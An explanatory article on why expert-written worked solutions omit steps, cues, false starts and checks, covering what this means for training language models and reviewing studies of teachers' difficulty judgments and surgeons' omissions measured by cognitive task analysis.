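# Expert blind spot and missing steps in expert-written worked solutions

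## What a worked solution records and how models are trained on it

A worked solution is a written answer to a problem that shows the steps leading to the result. Students find worked solutions in textbooks, on blackboards and on web forums. Experts write most of them, and the text is usually shorter and tidier than the thinking behind it. Psychologists and education researchers study that difference because students learn from these texts. It also matters to developers of language models, programs that generate text by predicting it a small piece at a time. They train models on worked solutions, so whatever the expert left out is also missing from the training data.

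### From solving to writing

An expert has usually solved a problem before starting to write the solution. They work it out on scratch paper or in their head, often with a wrong turn or two, then use memory and notes to reconstruct a route from the question to the answer. Finally, they write it up for a particular reader, such as a student, a referee or a fellow competitor. Parts of the reasoning can be lost at each of these stages.

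A small problem shows how much. Find all ordered pairs of positive integers x and y with 1/x + 1/y = 1/6. A clean solution needs two sentences:

> The equation is equivalent to (x − 6)(y − 6) = 36. The nine positive divisors of 36 give (7, 42), (8, 24), (9, 18), (10, 15), (12, 12), (15, 10), (18, 9), (24, 8) and (42, 7).

All of it is correct. Here is an invented but realistic record of how someone might have found it:

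> 1/y is positive, so 1/x is less than 1/6 and x is at least 7. x = 7 leaves 1/6 − 1/7 = 1/42, so y = 42. x = 8 gives y = 24, x = 9 gives 18, and x = 10 gives 15. x = 11 leaves 5/66, which doesn't give a whole number for y. I can't see where this list stops, so I'll clear the fractions instead. Multiplying 1/x + 1/y = 1/6 by 6xy gives 6y + 6x = xy, or xy − 6x − 6y = 0. This has a product xy and separate terms in x and y, so it is nearly a product of two brackets. (x − 6)(y − 6) expands to xy − 6x − 6y + 36, so adding 36 to both sides gives (x − 6)(y − 6) = 36. The factors could both be negative, but x and y are at least 1, so each factor is at least −5 and two negative factors multiply to at most 25. Both factors must therefore be positive, and I can find the solutions by going through the divisors of 36 and adding 6 to each factor. Checking one pair gives 1/7 + 1/42 = 6/42 + 1/42 = 7/42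 = 1/6.

The clean version omits steps, such as clearing the fractions and adding 36 to both sides. It also omits the cue, the feature that prompted the solver's next step, which here was the product xy beside the separate terms in x and y. Without the cue, the factored equation seems to appear for no reason. The false start is missing too, along with the solver's reason for abandoning it. It was a good idea, because if x and y were both greater than 12, the two fractions would add up to less than 1/6. The smaller number is therefore at most 12, which left the solver only one more value to try.

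Last, the solution leaves out the checks. Substituting the answers back into the equation catches algebra slips. If the solver had written 6 on the right instead of 36, the first pair would have been (7, 12), and 1/7 + 1/12 is 19/84, not 1/6. The argument about negative factors guards against an incomplete list. If the next exercise asks for all integer solutions, positive or negative, a student who copies the clean pattern will answer nine again. The right answer is seventeen, because eight of the nine negative factor pairs also give solutions. The ninth gives x = y = 0, which the original equation does not allow.

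### Why the material goes missing

Experts may be unable to report some of their reasoning. A skill practised long enough runs without conscious attention, which psychologists call automaticity. *Expert Blind Spot*, a 2001 conference paper by Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, cites think-aloud research in which experts working in their own field had less access than novices to memories of their own thought processes. Novices work deliberately, step by step, which leaves a memory they can inspect and put into words. *Expertise and Memory*, a textbook chapter for people who teach programming, describes a competent person as reasoning from A through B, C and D to E, while an expert goes from A to E in one step. This is only a metaphor, but it explains why an honest expert might write down just A and E and believe the account complete.

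Cues are especially easy to lose this way. *How Experts Differ from Novices* (National Academies Press) explains that experts' knowledge affects what they notice. A person who simply sees that an expression nearly factors has no deliberate act to recall. Feldon's *Implications of research on expertise for curriculum and pedagogy* (2007) reviewed research on experts' accounts of their own strategies and concluded that free recall brings errors and omissions into teaching materials, while structured methods such as cognitive task analysis lead to more effective instruction.

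Other omissions are deliberate. Writers save space by leaving gaps they expect readers to fill. *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (Andersen, 2020), a study based on interviews about refereeing, reports that mathematicians often do this in published proofs and that referees limit how many gaps of certain kinds get through. People learn to judge what a reader needs. For *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians* (2021), Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen interviewed a doctoral student and his supervisor who spent two years revising the student's very detailed first draft, largely to suit it to its expert audience.

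Solutions to competition problems also omit steps. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, call these solutions "didactic", meaning that they are written to be easy for people to read and leave out intermediate steps that those readers can fill in. One of their examples is a geometry solution that relies on an angle being acute without proving it.

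Writers who already know the answer also tend to set out the argument in logical order, which leaves out the wrong turns. *The Deductivist versus the Heuristic Approach* (1976), an appendix to the philosopher Imre Lakatos's book *Proofs and Refutations*, is the classic complaint about this. "Deductivist style hides the struggle, hides the adventure," Lakatos wrote. He objected that mathematical texts open with definitions and carefully worded theorems but omit the first rough conjecture, the counterexamples that broke it and the criticism that reshaped it.

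Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, noticed something similar when they compared solutions by former competition contestants with text from a language model. The model tended to write that angle A equals angle B, then that B equals C, and only then that the triangle is equilateral. The former contestants, who had worked the problem out informally beforehand, often put the conclusion before the steps that supported it.

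These causes need different remedies. An author who cut a step for brevity can restore it when asked, and one who tidied up the order may still have the scratch paper. An author for whom the step was automatic may not be aware of it, so asking for "more detail" could produce a longer solution that still omits the step.

### Two meanings of "expert blind spot"

Nathan and colleagues, who developed the term "expert blind spot", applied it to people whose advanced knowledge leads them to make assumptions about learners that the learners' performance contradicts. Their main example is the belief that beginners in algebra will find an equation easier than the same problem in words. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, Nathan and Petrosino (2003) looked for the effect in 48 trainee teachers. Those with more background in mathematics were more likely to think that students must master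 equations before they can solve story problems. Writers on teaching often blame skipped steps on an expert blind spot, but both papers study beliefs about difficulty, and neither measures how much experts leave out when they explain.

In its popular sense, "expert blind spot" refers to experts leaving out steps. Stewart's guide for university teachers, *How do Students Develop Mastery?*, lists "skipping steps with no conscious awareness of doing so" among the blind spot's effects. Stewart's sources for the idea include Nathan and Petrosino's study and another on how well experts predict novices' performance, so the guide cites research on misjudgment to support a claim about omission.

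Expert blind spot and missing steps may well share a cause, but either can occur without the other. A teacher can know which line will confuse the class and still cut it to fit the page, or write out every line and be wrong about which one is hard. Because evidence for one does not establish the other, it is safer to use "expert blind spot" only for the misjudgment of difficulty and "missing steps" for the omissions.

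### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the whole training process for a family of models whose training data they released in full. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from sources such as web pages and academic PDFs. A further 100 billion tokens followed, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. Publicly posted expert solutions can enter the training data at this stage, but they make up a very small share of it.

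Worked solutions enter training far more directly in supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect problems x, each with a reference solution y, and continue training the model so that it gives y a higher probability when it receives x. Formally, they maximise the sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over all the tokens yₜ of the solution. With the clean solution above as the reference, training makes (x − 6)(y − 6) = 36 more probable straight after the question. Early work on chat models used human-written demonstrations, according to *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026). The same paper warns that, on reasoning tasks, human solutions may be concise or unlike the model's own way of working, and training on them can then lead to superficial imitation or memorisation.

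Models can also write reference solutions. Many current models write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that precedes the final answer and may contain guesses, checks and fresh starts. Developers can collect traces from a strong model and fine-tune another model on them, a form of distillation. Ettinger and colleagues used such synthetic traces to fine-tune Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of their model.

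They also used model-written reasoning earlier, in the 100-billion-token stage. For one dataset, they added generated notes to existing mathematics and programming problems, under headings such as "problem classification", "common pitfalls" and "verification methods". They then had two OpenAI models write traces based on the notes. The headings roughly correspond to the cues, false starts and checks that a clean solution lacks. In a small trial, the dataset raised scores on a mathematics test by about 14 points over a strong baseline, but the trial did not measure how much of the gain came from the notes and how much from simply having more model-written reasoning.

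Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not use a reference solution. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, describes the work as split between two programs, a generator that has the model produce attempts and a trainer that uses those attempts to update the model. An automatic check, such as a comparison with the known final answer, determines which attempts earn a reward.

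The method needs problems of the right difficulty. The Olmo developers discarded problems the model already solved too often to learn much from, and Mendes and colleagues point out that a problem the model never solves gives no signal. The check also tests only the final answer. If the task is to count the ordered pairs in the example, any trace ending in "9" passes, whether or not it ruled out negative factors.

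Training at this stage can still use expert solutions. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that splits an expert's solution into a series of actions and rewards the model for how closely each of its actions resembles the expert's. The model can then learn from a problem even when all its attempts fail. The reward does not account for steps the expert left out.

### Measuring the result

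A model that samples its answers can solve a problem on one try and miss it on the next, so researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, they draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With four answers, one of them right, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%, and pass@1 is 25%, which is just the average accuracy of a single try. The researchers then average over all the problems in the test.

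Mendes and colleagues draw 128 answers per problem and report pass@k for k from 1 to 128, because training can raise the score at one end of that range while lowering it at the other. A high pass@128 with a low pass@1 means the model can reach the right answer but seldom does on a given try. Pass@128 does not measure whether the model could pick that answer out from the other 127.

### Where the expert solutions come from

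Many of the worked solutions used to train models were written for human readers. Mendes and colleagues built one training set from 417 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Official solutions are hard to find online, so they used ones that members of the Art of Problem Solving community had written for each other. Another set has 669 Olympiad proof problems, for which they got permission to use solutions from the website of Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team.

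Developers also pay for new material. Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI* describes how AI training companies hire freelance physicists, mathematicians and others to create sample problems, solutions and grading rubrics. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg put one contractor's gross annualised revenue from such work at nearly $1 billion. Part of that money pays for grading answers written by models rather than for writing worked solutions. Mendes and colleagues estimate that a single expert-written example for a hard problem could cost more than $1,000.

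## Judgment studies: how well experts predict what novices find hard

In the strict sense, expert blind spot means misjudging how hard a task is for novices. To measure it, researchers ask teachers or other experts to predict how novices will do on a task, then compare the predictions with the novices' performance. Some ask experts to rank problems from easiest to hardest, while others ask them to estimate what share of a class will succeed or how long a beginner will need. These studies do not ask experts to write explanations, so the results show only what experts expect of learners.

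### Ranking algebra problems

Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *An investigation of teachers' beliefs of students' algebra development*, asked 105 elementary, middle and high school teachers to rank mathematics problems of six types by how hard they expected students to find them. In the arithmetic problems the unknown was the result of a calculation, while in the algebra problems it came at the start, so the solver had to work back to it. Each kind appeared as a story, a "word equation" (a sentence about bare numbers) and a symbolic equation.

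A companion paper, *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning* (2000), gives the students' scores. The two researchers tested 76 students at an urban high school, then 171 a year later. All were near the end of a first algebra course or had moved on to geometry. In the story versions of the problems, a waiter named Ted works 6 hours and earns $81.90, of which $66 is tips.

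| Problem type | Example | Correct, 76 students | Correct, 171 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic story | Subtract Ted's tips from his earnings, then divide by his hours | 73% | 80% |
| Arithmetic word equation | Take 66 from 81.90 and divide by 6 | 67% | 74% |
| Arithmetic equation | (81.90 − 66) / 6 = x | 53% | 56% |
| Algebra story | Ted's hourly wage times 6, plus his tips, came to $81.90 | 59% | 60% |
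| Algebra word equation | Some number times 6, plus 66, is 81.90 | 54% | 48% |
| Algebra equation | x × 6 + 66 = 81.90 | 37% | 29% |

Nathan and colleagues summarised these results as under 30% correct on equations and over 50% on verbal problems. The full figures are less stark, since only the second group scored below 30%, and only on algebra equations. Still, equations were the hardest format for both groups in arithmetic and algebra.

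The high school teachers expected the opposite, ranking verbal problems as harder than equations and algebra stories as hardest of all. They reasoned that equations were "pure math", while a student would have to translate a story into an equation before solving it. Middle school teachers, who had taken less university mathematics, expected stories and word equations to be easiest.

To compare rankings with results, the researchers used Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of problem types and checks whether teachers and students put the two in the same order:

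τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six types make 15 pairs, so if there were no ties, the middle school teachers' τ of 0.733 means 13 pairs were in the right order and 2 in the wrong one. The high school teachers had a τ of 0.

The teachers knew more about their students than a τ of zero might suggest. Nathan and Koedinger describe the belief behind their mistake as the symbol-precedence view, which holds that students master arithmetic before algebra and, within each, learn to handle symbols before words. Following this view exactly would mean ranking the three arithmetic types first and the three algebra types after them, with the equation first in each set. Compared with the first group of students, that order gets seven of the nine comparisons between arithmetic and algebra right and all six comparisons between formats wrong. With seven comparisons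 right and eight wrong overall, τ is close to zero.

With only six averages, reversing a single pair changes τ by 0.13, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. In the companion study, 67 teachers of grades 7 to 12 ranked the same kinds of problem, with a τ of 0.61, despite making the same mistake about format. Most (84%) correctly ranked arithmetic as easier than algebra, but only eight consistently ranked equations as harder than verbal problems. Nathan and Koedinger also surveyed 35 mathematics education researchers, recruited from an online group about algebra teaching, and only 23% consistently ranked equations as hardest.

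The students' written work helps explain the gap. On more than half of the algebra stories, students in the first group worked backwards, a method Nathan and Koedinger call unwinding. For Ted's wage, they would subtract $66 from $81.90 and divide the remaining $15.90 by 6 to get $2.65, without writing an x. Unwinding and guess-and-test each led to a right answer around 70% of the time, while manipulating symbols did so about half the time. One proposed explanation is that the informal methods have built-in checks. For example, a student who guesses a wage has to run the calculation forward to test it. Students left 30% of the algebra equations blank.

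Nathan and Koedinger also tested the symbol-precedence view as an account of how individual students develop. The view predicts that students who can solve verbal arithmetic problems can also solve arithmetic equations. In the first group, 62% of students had scores that fitted this view, and 91% had scores that fitted a rival model in which verbal skill comes first. Many students fitted both models, for instance because they could solve everything or nothing. Only 7% fitted symbol precedence alone, while 36% fitted only the verbal model. The researchers tested each student only once, so they inferred the order of learning from differences between students.

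### Textbooks as a rival explanation

The teachers' rankings may reflect their textbooks more than their own expertise. The two textbook series used in the 67 teachers' district teach arithmetic in symbols, then in stories, and then do the same for algebra. The teachers' rankings matched that sequence with a τ of 0.867, more closely than they matched what students found hard. Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, cite an analysis in which 9 of 10 textbooks introduced new topics in symbols and brought in stories later. A teacher who plans lessons from such a book could absorb its order without knowing any advanced mathematics. Teachers and textbook authors may instead share an outlook, and we cannot tell from the rankings which explanation is right.

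Some teachers' remarks suggest that expertise influenced their judgments. One algebra teacher told the researchers that equations of this kind could be solved "without thinking", which is probably true for that teacher. But middle and high school teachers differ in their pupils and books as well as their mathematical training, so the contrast between them does not establish that expertise explains their different judgments.

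Trainee teachers offer a better test because they have spent little time planning lessons from textbooks. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, Nathan and Petrosino found the link they had predicted between advanced mathematics and putting equations first. It held regardless of the trainees' programme or teaching plans.

Lo (2006) gives the size of the difference in *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, a dissertation that repeated the study. By Lo's account, Nathan and Petrosino measured training by courses taken, comparing trainees who had completed calculus or more with those who had not completed precalculus. The rankings of the 16 trainees in the first group had an average correlation of 0.72 with the symbol-precedence order, compared with 0.48 for the 13 in the second group, so both groups' rankings tended to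 follow that order. People who take more mathematics also spend longer with mathematics textbooks, so even this comparison only partly separates the two explanations.

Lo gave 40 trainees an algebra test and divided them at the median score. The rankings of 18 of the 20 high scorers and 11 of the 20 low scorers were statistically compatible with symbol precedence. A ranking of only six problems has a wide margin of error, so rankings that match symbol precedence loosely can still count as compatible. Lo also reports average correlations of 0.86 for the high scorers, after removing two outliers, and 0.42 for the low scorers.

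The replication supports a link between mathematical knowledge and symbol precedence, but it has a confound of its own. Thirteen of the high scorers were training to teach in secondary schools and 15 of the low scorers in elementary schools, so the two groups may have had different pupils in mind. Lo also interviewed a high scorer who expected verbal problems to be easier, so trainees who are strong in algebra do not always hold the symbol-precedence view.

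### When equations really are easier

The student results above come from problems in which the unknown appears once. Koedinger, Alibali and Nathan (2008), in *Trade-Offs Between Grounded and Abstract Representations*, added problems in which it appears twice, and students did better on those when they were written as equations than as stories.

In one problem, a shopper pays $38.24 for jeans after a 15% discount, and the student has to find the original price. Working backward from the sale price fails because the discount is a share of the unknown original price. Many students took 15% of the sale price and added it back, which gives $43.98. The equation x − 0.15x = 38.24 simplifies to 0.85x = 38.24, which gives the right answer, $44.99. Among 153 students in college algebra courses, 29% solved the equation and only 4% solved the story problem. They also did better with equations on the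 other two problems of this type. So did 65 students at Carnegie Mellon University, most of them strong in mathematics, on all three problems.

Even on the simpler problems, the college algebra students did better on stories only because of one item. They did about equally well on 7x + 0.12 = 2.57 and its matching story about doughnuts, and on another pair they did better with the equation. But only 23% solved (x − 64) ÷ 3 = 20.50, while 83% solved the story version about a lottery win. Koedinger and colleagues point out that this form of equation is rare in textbooks. The students seem to have had trouble reading unfamiliar notation, which would also explain why the high school students found word equations easier than symbols, even though neither includes a story.

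Young children can show the opposite pattern and find equations easier than stories. Koedinger and Nathan describe an earlier study in which all the first graders solved 6 − 2, but only 27% solved a matching story about how many fewer marbles one child has than another. Equations can also be easier in more complex algebra, which makes beginning algebra the exception.

This weakens the case that the high school teachers no longer understood how beginners think. They may have applied a rule that works for harder algebra to easier problems. The instructions to the 67 teachers even described the problems as representative of a broader set. Their rankings were still wrong for these problems, but overgeneralising from later material is a different fault from being unable to imagine what novices find difficult.

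### Estimating how many students will succeed

A ranking can be perfect even if the teacher greatly overestimates how well every student will do. Hellmann and Nückles (2013), in *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers*, therefore asked for numerical estimates. In their study, 34 trainee teachers and 13 working teachers solved ten tasks under a time limit. After each task, they rated how difficult they had found it and estimated how many students in an imaginary ninth-grade class of 30 would get it right.

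Half the tasks had a format meant to help novices. In an angle problem, for example, the helpful version printed the measurements close together, while the ordinary version scattered them over the page. Other helpful versions included step-by-step guidance or a worked example.

Ninth graders solved 51% of the helpful versions and 44% of the ordinary ones. The trainees predicted 58% and 60%, overestimating by 7 and 16 percentage points. Working teachers were closer. They overestimated by about 6 points on the ordinary tasks and hardly at all on the helpful ones, and neither error was statistically significant. Hellmann and Nückles suggest that teaching experience reduces the bias. That may be right, but the sample included only 13 teachers, and the difference between teachers and trainees was not statistically significant.

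Both groups gave nearly the same estimate for both versions, so they missed the benefit of the extra help. This is the judgment finding most closely related to the problem of missing steps, because an expert who expects added guidance to help little has little reason to write it. The study did not test whether the participants would have left the guidance out.

Hellmann and Nückles attribute the error to the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices hinders people who know more. The trainees found the helpful versions slightly harder for themselves. The working teachers reported no reliable difference but misjudged the benefit in the same way, so the explanation fits them less well. A simpler account is that people judge others by themselves. In both groups, the estimates followed the participants' own sense of effort more closely than the students' results, though having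 just solved each task themselves may have strengthened that tendency.

These studies all compare people who differ in many ways besides expertise. Tullis and Feder (2023), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, instead changed what people knew. Their participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. As they learned the answers, they became worse at predicting what novices knew. This is firmer evidence that knowledge itself causes the misjudgment, because the same people made estimates as their knowledge grew. However, a trivia answer is a single fact, and the difficulty of a long solution also depends on how many decisions it requires and in what order.

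### Improving the predictions

Telling experts to think like beginners does not seem to be enough. *The Curse of Expertise*, a 1999 paper by Hinds, is a standard reference for the finding that experts misjudge how long novices need for a task. According to the training company OpenSesame, Hinds tried to correct the estimates in two ways, first by asking experts to recall how long they themselves had taken to learn, and later by giving them a list of problems that beginners commonly run into. Neither helped. OpenSesame concludes that experts cannot set aside what they know however hard they try, but two unsuccessful prompts are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Its practical advice, to test the material on real learners and time them, is sounder.

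*Confronting Teachersʼ Beliefs About Studentsʼ Algebra Development* (Nathan, 2004) reports a small study in which evidence from students changed some teachers' minds. At a morning workshop, five high school algebra teachers ranked the six types of problem. They then saw how other teachers had ranked them, which methods students used, how often each method worked and where students went wrong. They also scored four sample solutions.

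Before the five teachers saw the workshop material, their average ranking had a correlation of 0.9 with the symbol-precedence order. About a month later the correlation was 0.15, and some of the teachers' written reasons mentioned how easily students make mistakes when they manipulate symbols. All five had volunteered, there was no comparison group, and the second ranking used the same kinds of problem that the workshop had explained. Nathan did not ask the teachers to judge any other topic, so they may just have remembered the finding.

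## Omission counts: experts' instructions compared with fuller records of the task

Researchers measure what experts leave out of their explanations by recording an expert teaching or describing a task, comparing the recording with a fuller list of what the task involves, and counting the missing items. Most of these counts come from surgery, where experts often teach by talking through a procedure as they perform it.

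### How the counting works

The fuller list comes from cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interview and observation methods for identifying the decisions and cues behind skilled work. Researchers often call the finished list a "gold standard". In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) describe how they made such a list for open cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through a membrane at the front of the throat and inserts a breathing tube.

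The researchers interviewed six trauma surgeons separately. Each answered questions about the goal, the equipment, when to operate and when not to, the main steps, and the choices along the way, including what would make them choose one option over another. Each surgeon then corrected a write-up of their own interview. The researchers merged the six accounts into one document and sent it to all six surgeons for another round of corrections.

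With a list like this, the calculation is simple:

omission rate = items on the list that the expert did not mention / all items on the list

The number of omissions depends heavily on what researchers count as mentioning an item. "Make the incision" states what to do, while "make a vertical incision of 1.5 to 2.5 cm" begins to explain how. Researchers may score an explanation for both, and they usually count decisions separately from actions.

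Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, made all of these distinctions in an early study of colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. They filmed three colorectal surgeons, all recognised in their department as outstanding teachers, as each taught a trainee who only watched. The researchers told the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory and tried to name anything they had left out. An interviewer then went through the recording with them and asked about the thinking behind each part.

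The interviews produced a list of 26 essential steps, such as getting the camera past a particular bend in the bowel. A separate list covered decisions, such as judging how hard to push without causing harm. The surgeons mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps but explained how to carry out only 26% to 50% of them. They described 25% to 43% of the decisions.

### The cricothyrotomy study

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) improved on this design by having other surgeons help make the list. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, then interviewed them and three more surgeons about it. They drew up a gold standard of 46 items and compared the filmed teaching with it.

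| Type of item | Number on the list | Average number omitted | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The surgeons therefore mentioned about half of the 27 actions but explained how to perform only 13% of the 27, or between three and four. A trainee who already knew how to do each step might have managed with these instructions, but a beginner would have had to watch closely or ask.

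Simplifying for the trainee can't explain much of what the surgeons left out. Teachers often simplify for beginners, so a short lesson doesn't prove that the teacher has lost access to the rest. But when an interviewer asked the same surgeons to describe the procedure, with no trainee to overload, they still produced only 44% of the list before any prompting, close to the 40% or so that they had covered while teaching.

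Prompting raised the average from 44% to 66%, so the surgeons evidently knew some of the missing material and could state it when asked the right question. They still left out about a third of the list. Some of those items may have been too automatic to report even with help. Others may have been things that their colleagues do and they don't, or that they did not consider part of the procedure.

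### Where the 70% figure comes from

Writers on training often say that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions. Yates, Feldon and Clark (2011) gave this figure for complex tasks in general, without citing a study, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a notice for a professional workshop. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* later repeated it as a typical rate for medical experts.

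The closest match for this comparison is a study of how surgeons insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing through a damaged artery in the thigh. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons to describe the procedure. Four described it from memory, five had visual aids and surgical instruments to hand, and one, chosen at random, gave a cognitive task analysis interview. An eleventh surgeon approved the protocol produced from that interview. The surgeons who worked from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

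The paper came out a year after the workshop notice, but the figure may have circulated before publication, since four of its researchers, including Yates, had written a technical report on task analysis and simulators in 2008. The paper also contains a second 70% figure that is easy to confuse with the omission rate. Clark and colleagues describe the interview as about 70% more complete and accurate than the unaided accounts, which does not imply that those accounts omitted 70% of the task.

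The two studies of filmed teaching gave similar results. The omission rate for decisions was 73% in the cricothyrotomy study and averaged about 65% for the three colonoscopy surgeons. But both percentages are based on small counts. The cricothyrotomy list had only five decisions, so one more or one fewer omission changes a surgeon's rate by 20 percentage points. Across all three surgeons in that study, 73% means roughly 11 omissions out of a possible 15.

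The colonoscopy paper says its decision list has 14 items in some places and 16 in others. The scores suggest 16, because they include 25%, and 25% of 14 isn't a whole number. Several items also overlap. One is noticing difficulty in passing the camera, and two others are noticing the same difficulty at particular places in the bowel. A surgeon who gave one general warning could lose marks on the specific ones. Merging the three items could have changed the omission rate, even if every surgeon had said exactly the same things.

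The three studies are not independent. Sullivan and Clark worked on both the colonoscopy and the shunt studies, and the cricothyrotomy study came from the university where both worked. All three studies used related interview methods and similar ideas about what a decision is. Their roughly matching results are somewhat reassuring, but another group might divide the procedures differently.

The list of decisions may also include some that an expert did not have to make in a particular case. The colonoscopy list includes choosing between two types of wire loop for removing a polyp. If the patient had no polyps, the surgeon did not face that choice and had little reason to discuss it. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that a more difficult case might have led their surgeons to recall more. A count of this kind therefore can't support the popular claim that experts omit 70% of the decisions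 *they make*.

Outside surgery, Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, studied how people design experiments and evaluate the results. Participants omitted at least 48% of the steps they had taken. That is lower than 70%, but it counts steps of all kinds, and surgeons also omitted fewer actions than decisions, so the results may not conflict. Feldon's participants ranged from experts to non-experts, which is a bigger problem for the usual explanation that expertise causes the omissions. The three surgical studies show that experts omit a lot, but none counted how much a less experienced doctor would leave out, so they can't show that expertise is the reason.

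When a small number of expert surgeons described a procedure aloud, they left out more than half of the decisions that structured interviews later identified. None of them was writing a worked solution to a mathematics problem, which an author can reread and revise, so there is no good reason to apply the 70% figure to textbooks or competition solutions.

Even the more careful results can change when other papers cite them. The article on newborns reports that training based on task analysis led surgical experts to describe 22% more steps than unprompted teaching did. This figure appears to come from the cricothyrotomy study, where the share of steps described rose from 44% to 66% during an interview, not a lesson. That is a rise of 22 percentage points, or about 50% more steps.

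### Is the full list really full?

The gold standard is compiled from experts' own descriptions, so it seems odd to measure their omissions against it if they can't describe their skill reliably. The problem is worst in the colonoscopy study, because the researchers scored the teaching of the same three surgeons who supplied the list. Sullivan and colleagues looked for an established standard in the literature and found none. They also had only one analyst, so they could not check whether another would have drawn the same list from the same interviews.

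Errors in the list could push the omission rate either way. If a step is so automatic that nobody mentions it even under questioning, it never gets onto the list, and the true rate is higher than the measured one. But a list that combines several people's accounts can contain one surgeon's personal habits. Another surgeon who works differently would then seem to have omitted a step, which makes the measured rate too high.

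The interviewer matters too. *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* (Koh, Koedinger and colleagues, 2015) analysed eight interviews that one experienced practitioner conducted with six biology experts. In 171 of 473 turns, the interviewer restated what the expert had just said to check it, and in 68 the interviewer asked how the expert chose between alternatives. The interviewer tended to ask further questions when an answer included words such as "determine" or "decide", which suggested a choice the expert had not yet explained.

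Sometimes the interviewer also proposed a plausible sequence that the expert had not described and asked whether it was right. Koh and colleagues see this as a useful way to uncover decisions the expert had skipped. It probably is, but an expert with no memory of a step could respond with a sensible guess about what they must have done, which would look the same on the list as a real memory. Koh and colleagues also warn that results can vary with the interviewer's skill and point of view.

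A record of what people did would be a better standard than what they later said. A video can show whether a surgeon tested the equipment, but not why they decided to stop pushing. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, came closer to this standard by studying researchers as they designed simulated experiments and analysed the data. Their explanations of how they had worked were largely inaccurate. Those who did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model or sizing up a situation, also made more inaccurate statements. This fits the finding that surgeons omit decisions more often than actions. It also suggests that experts may fill a gap with a reason that isn't the real one, which omission counts can miss.

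### Teaching from the fuller list

Teaching from the list is another way to test it, because extra items that are only padding or guesswork should not help learners much. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to one of two cricothyrotomy lessons. Fourteen had the usual lesson, with slides, a demonstration on a model, and guided practice. The other twelve had the same kind of lesson, but with slides, an instructor's script and a practice aid based on the interviews with the six surgeons.

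Surgeons who did not know which lesson each trainee had received then watched them operate on a model. The interview-based group averaged 17.75 out of 19 and the others 15.14. To compare results across tests with different scales, researchers often use Hedges's g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. Here the spread is about 2.42 points, so

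g ≈ (17.75 − 15.14) / 2.42 × 0.97 ≈ 1.05.

That is a large effect, but the trial favoured the new lesson in some ways. The researchers wrote both the lesson and the 19-point marking checklist from the same interview document. The instructor who taught the new lesson was also one of the six surgeons interviewed, while the other group's instructor had seen none of the material. The researchers did match the two instructors for experience and teaching ratings.

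On a written test of the actions and decisions, the interview-based group scored 18.17 and the usual group 16.71. The difference was not statistically significant, but a trial with 26 people can easily miss a moderate benefit. The paper's figures also need some caution, because its breakdown of the trainees' confidence ratings lists groups of 10 and 21, which don't match the 12 and 14 in the trial.

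In *Translating Expertise into Effective Instruction*, Feldon, Timmerman, Stowe and Showman (2010) report a larger trial in an undergraduate biology course. They based extra lessons for the laboratory classes on interviews with expert biologists about scientific inquiry. Students who received these lessons wrote better laboratory reports and were less likely to drop the course than students whose lessons did not draw on the interviews. Scientific inquiry is closer to academic problem solving than surgery is, because much of the skill lies in deciding what a result means.

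Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) found an average effect of g = 0.871 in *Cognitive Task Analysis–Based Training*, a meta-analysis of many such comparisons. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would put the average learner in the task-analysis group ahead of about 81% of the comparison group. Effects varied considerably between studies, partly depending on the interview method and the kind of training, so the average is a poor predictor of the gain from any one course.

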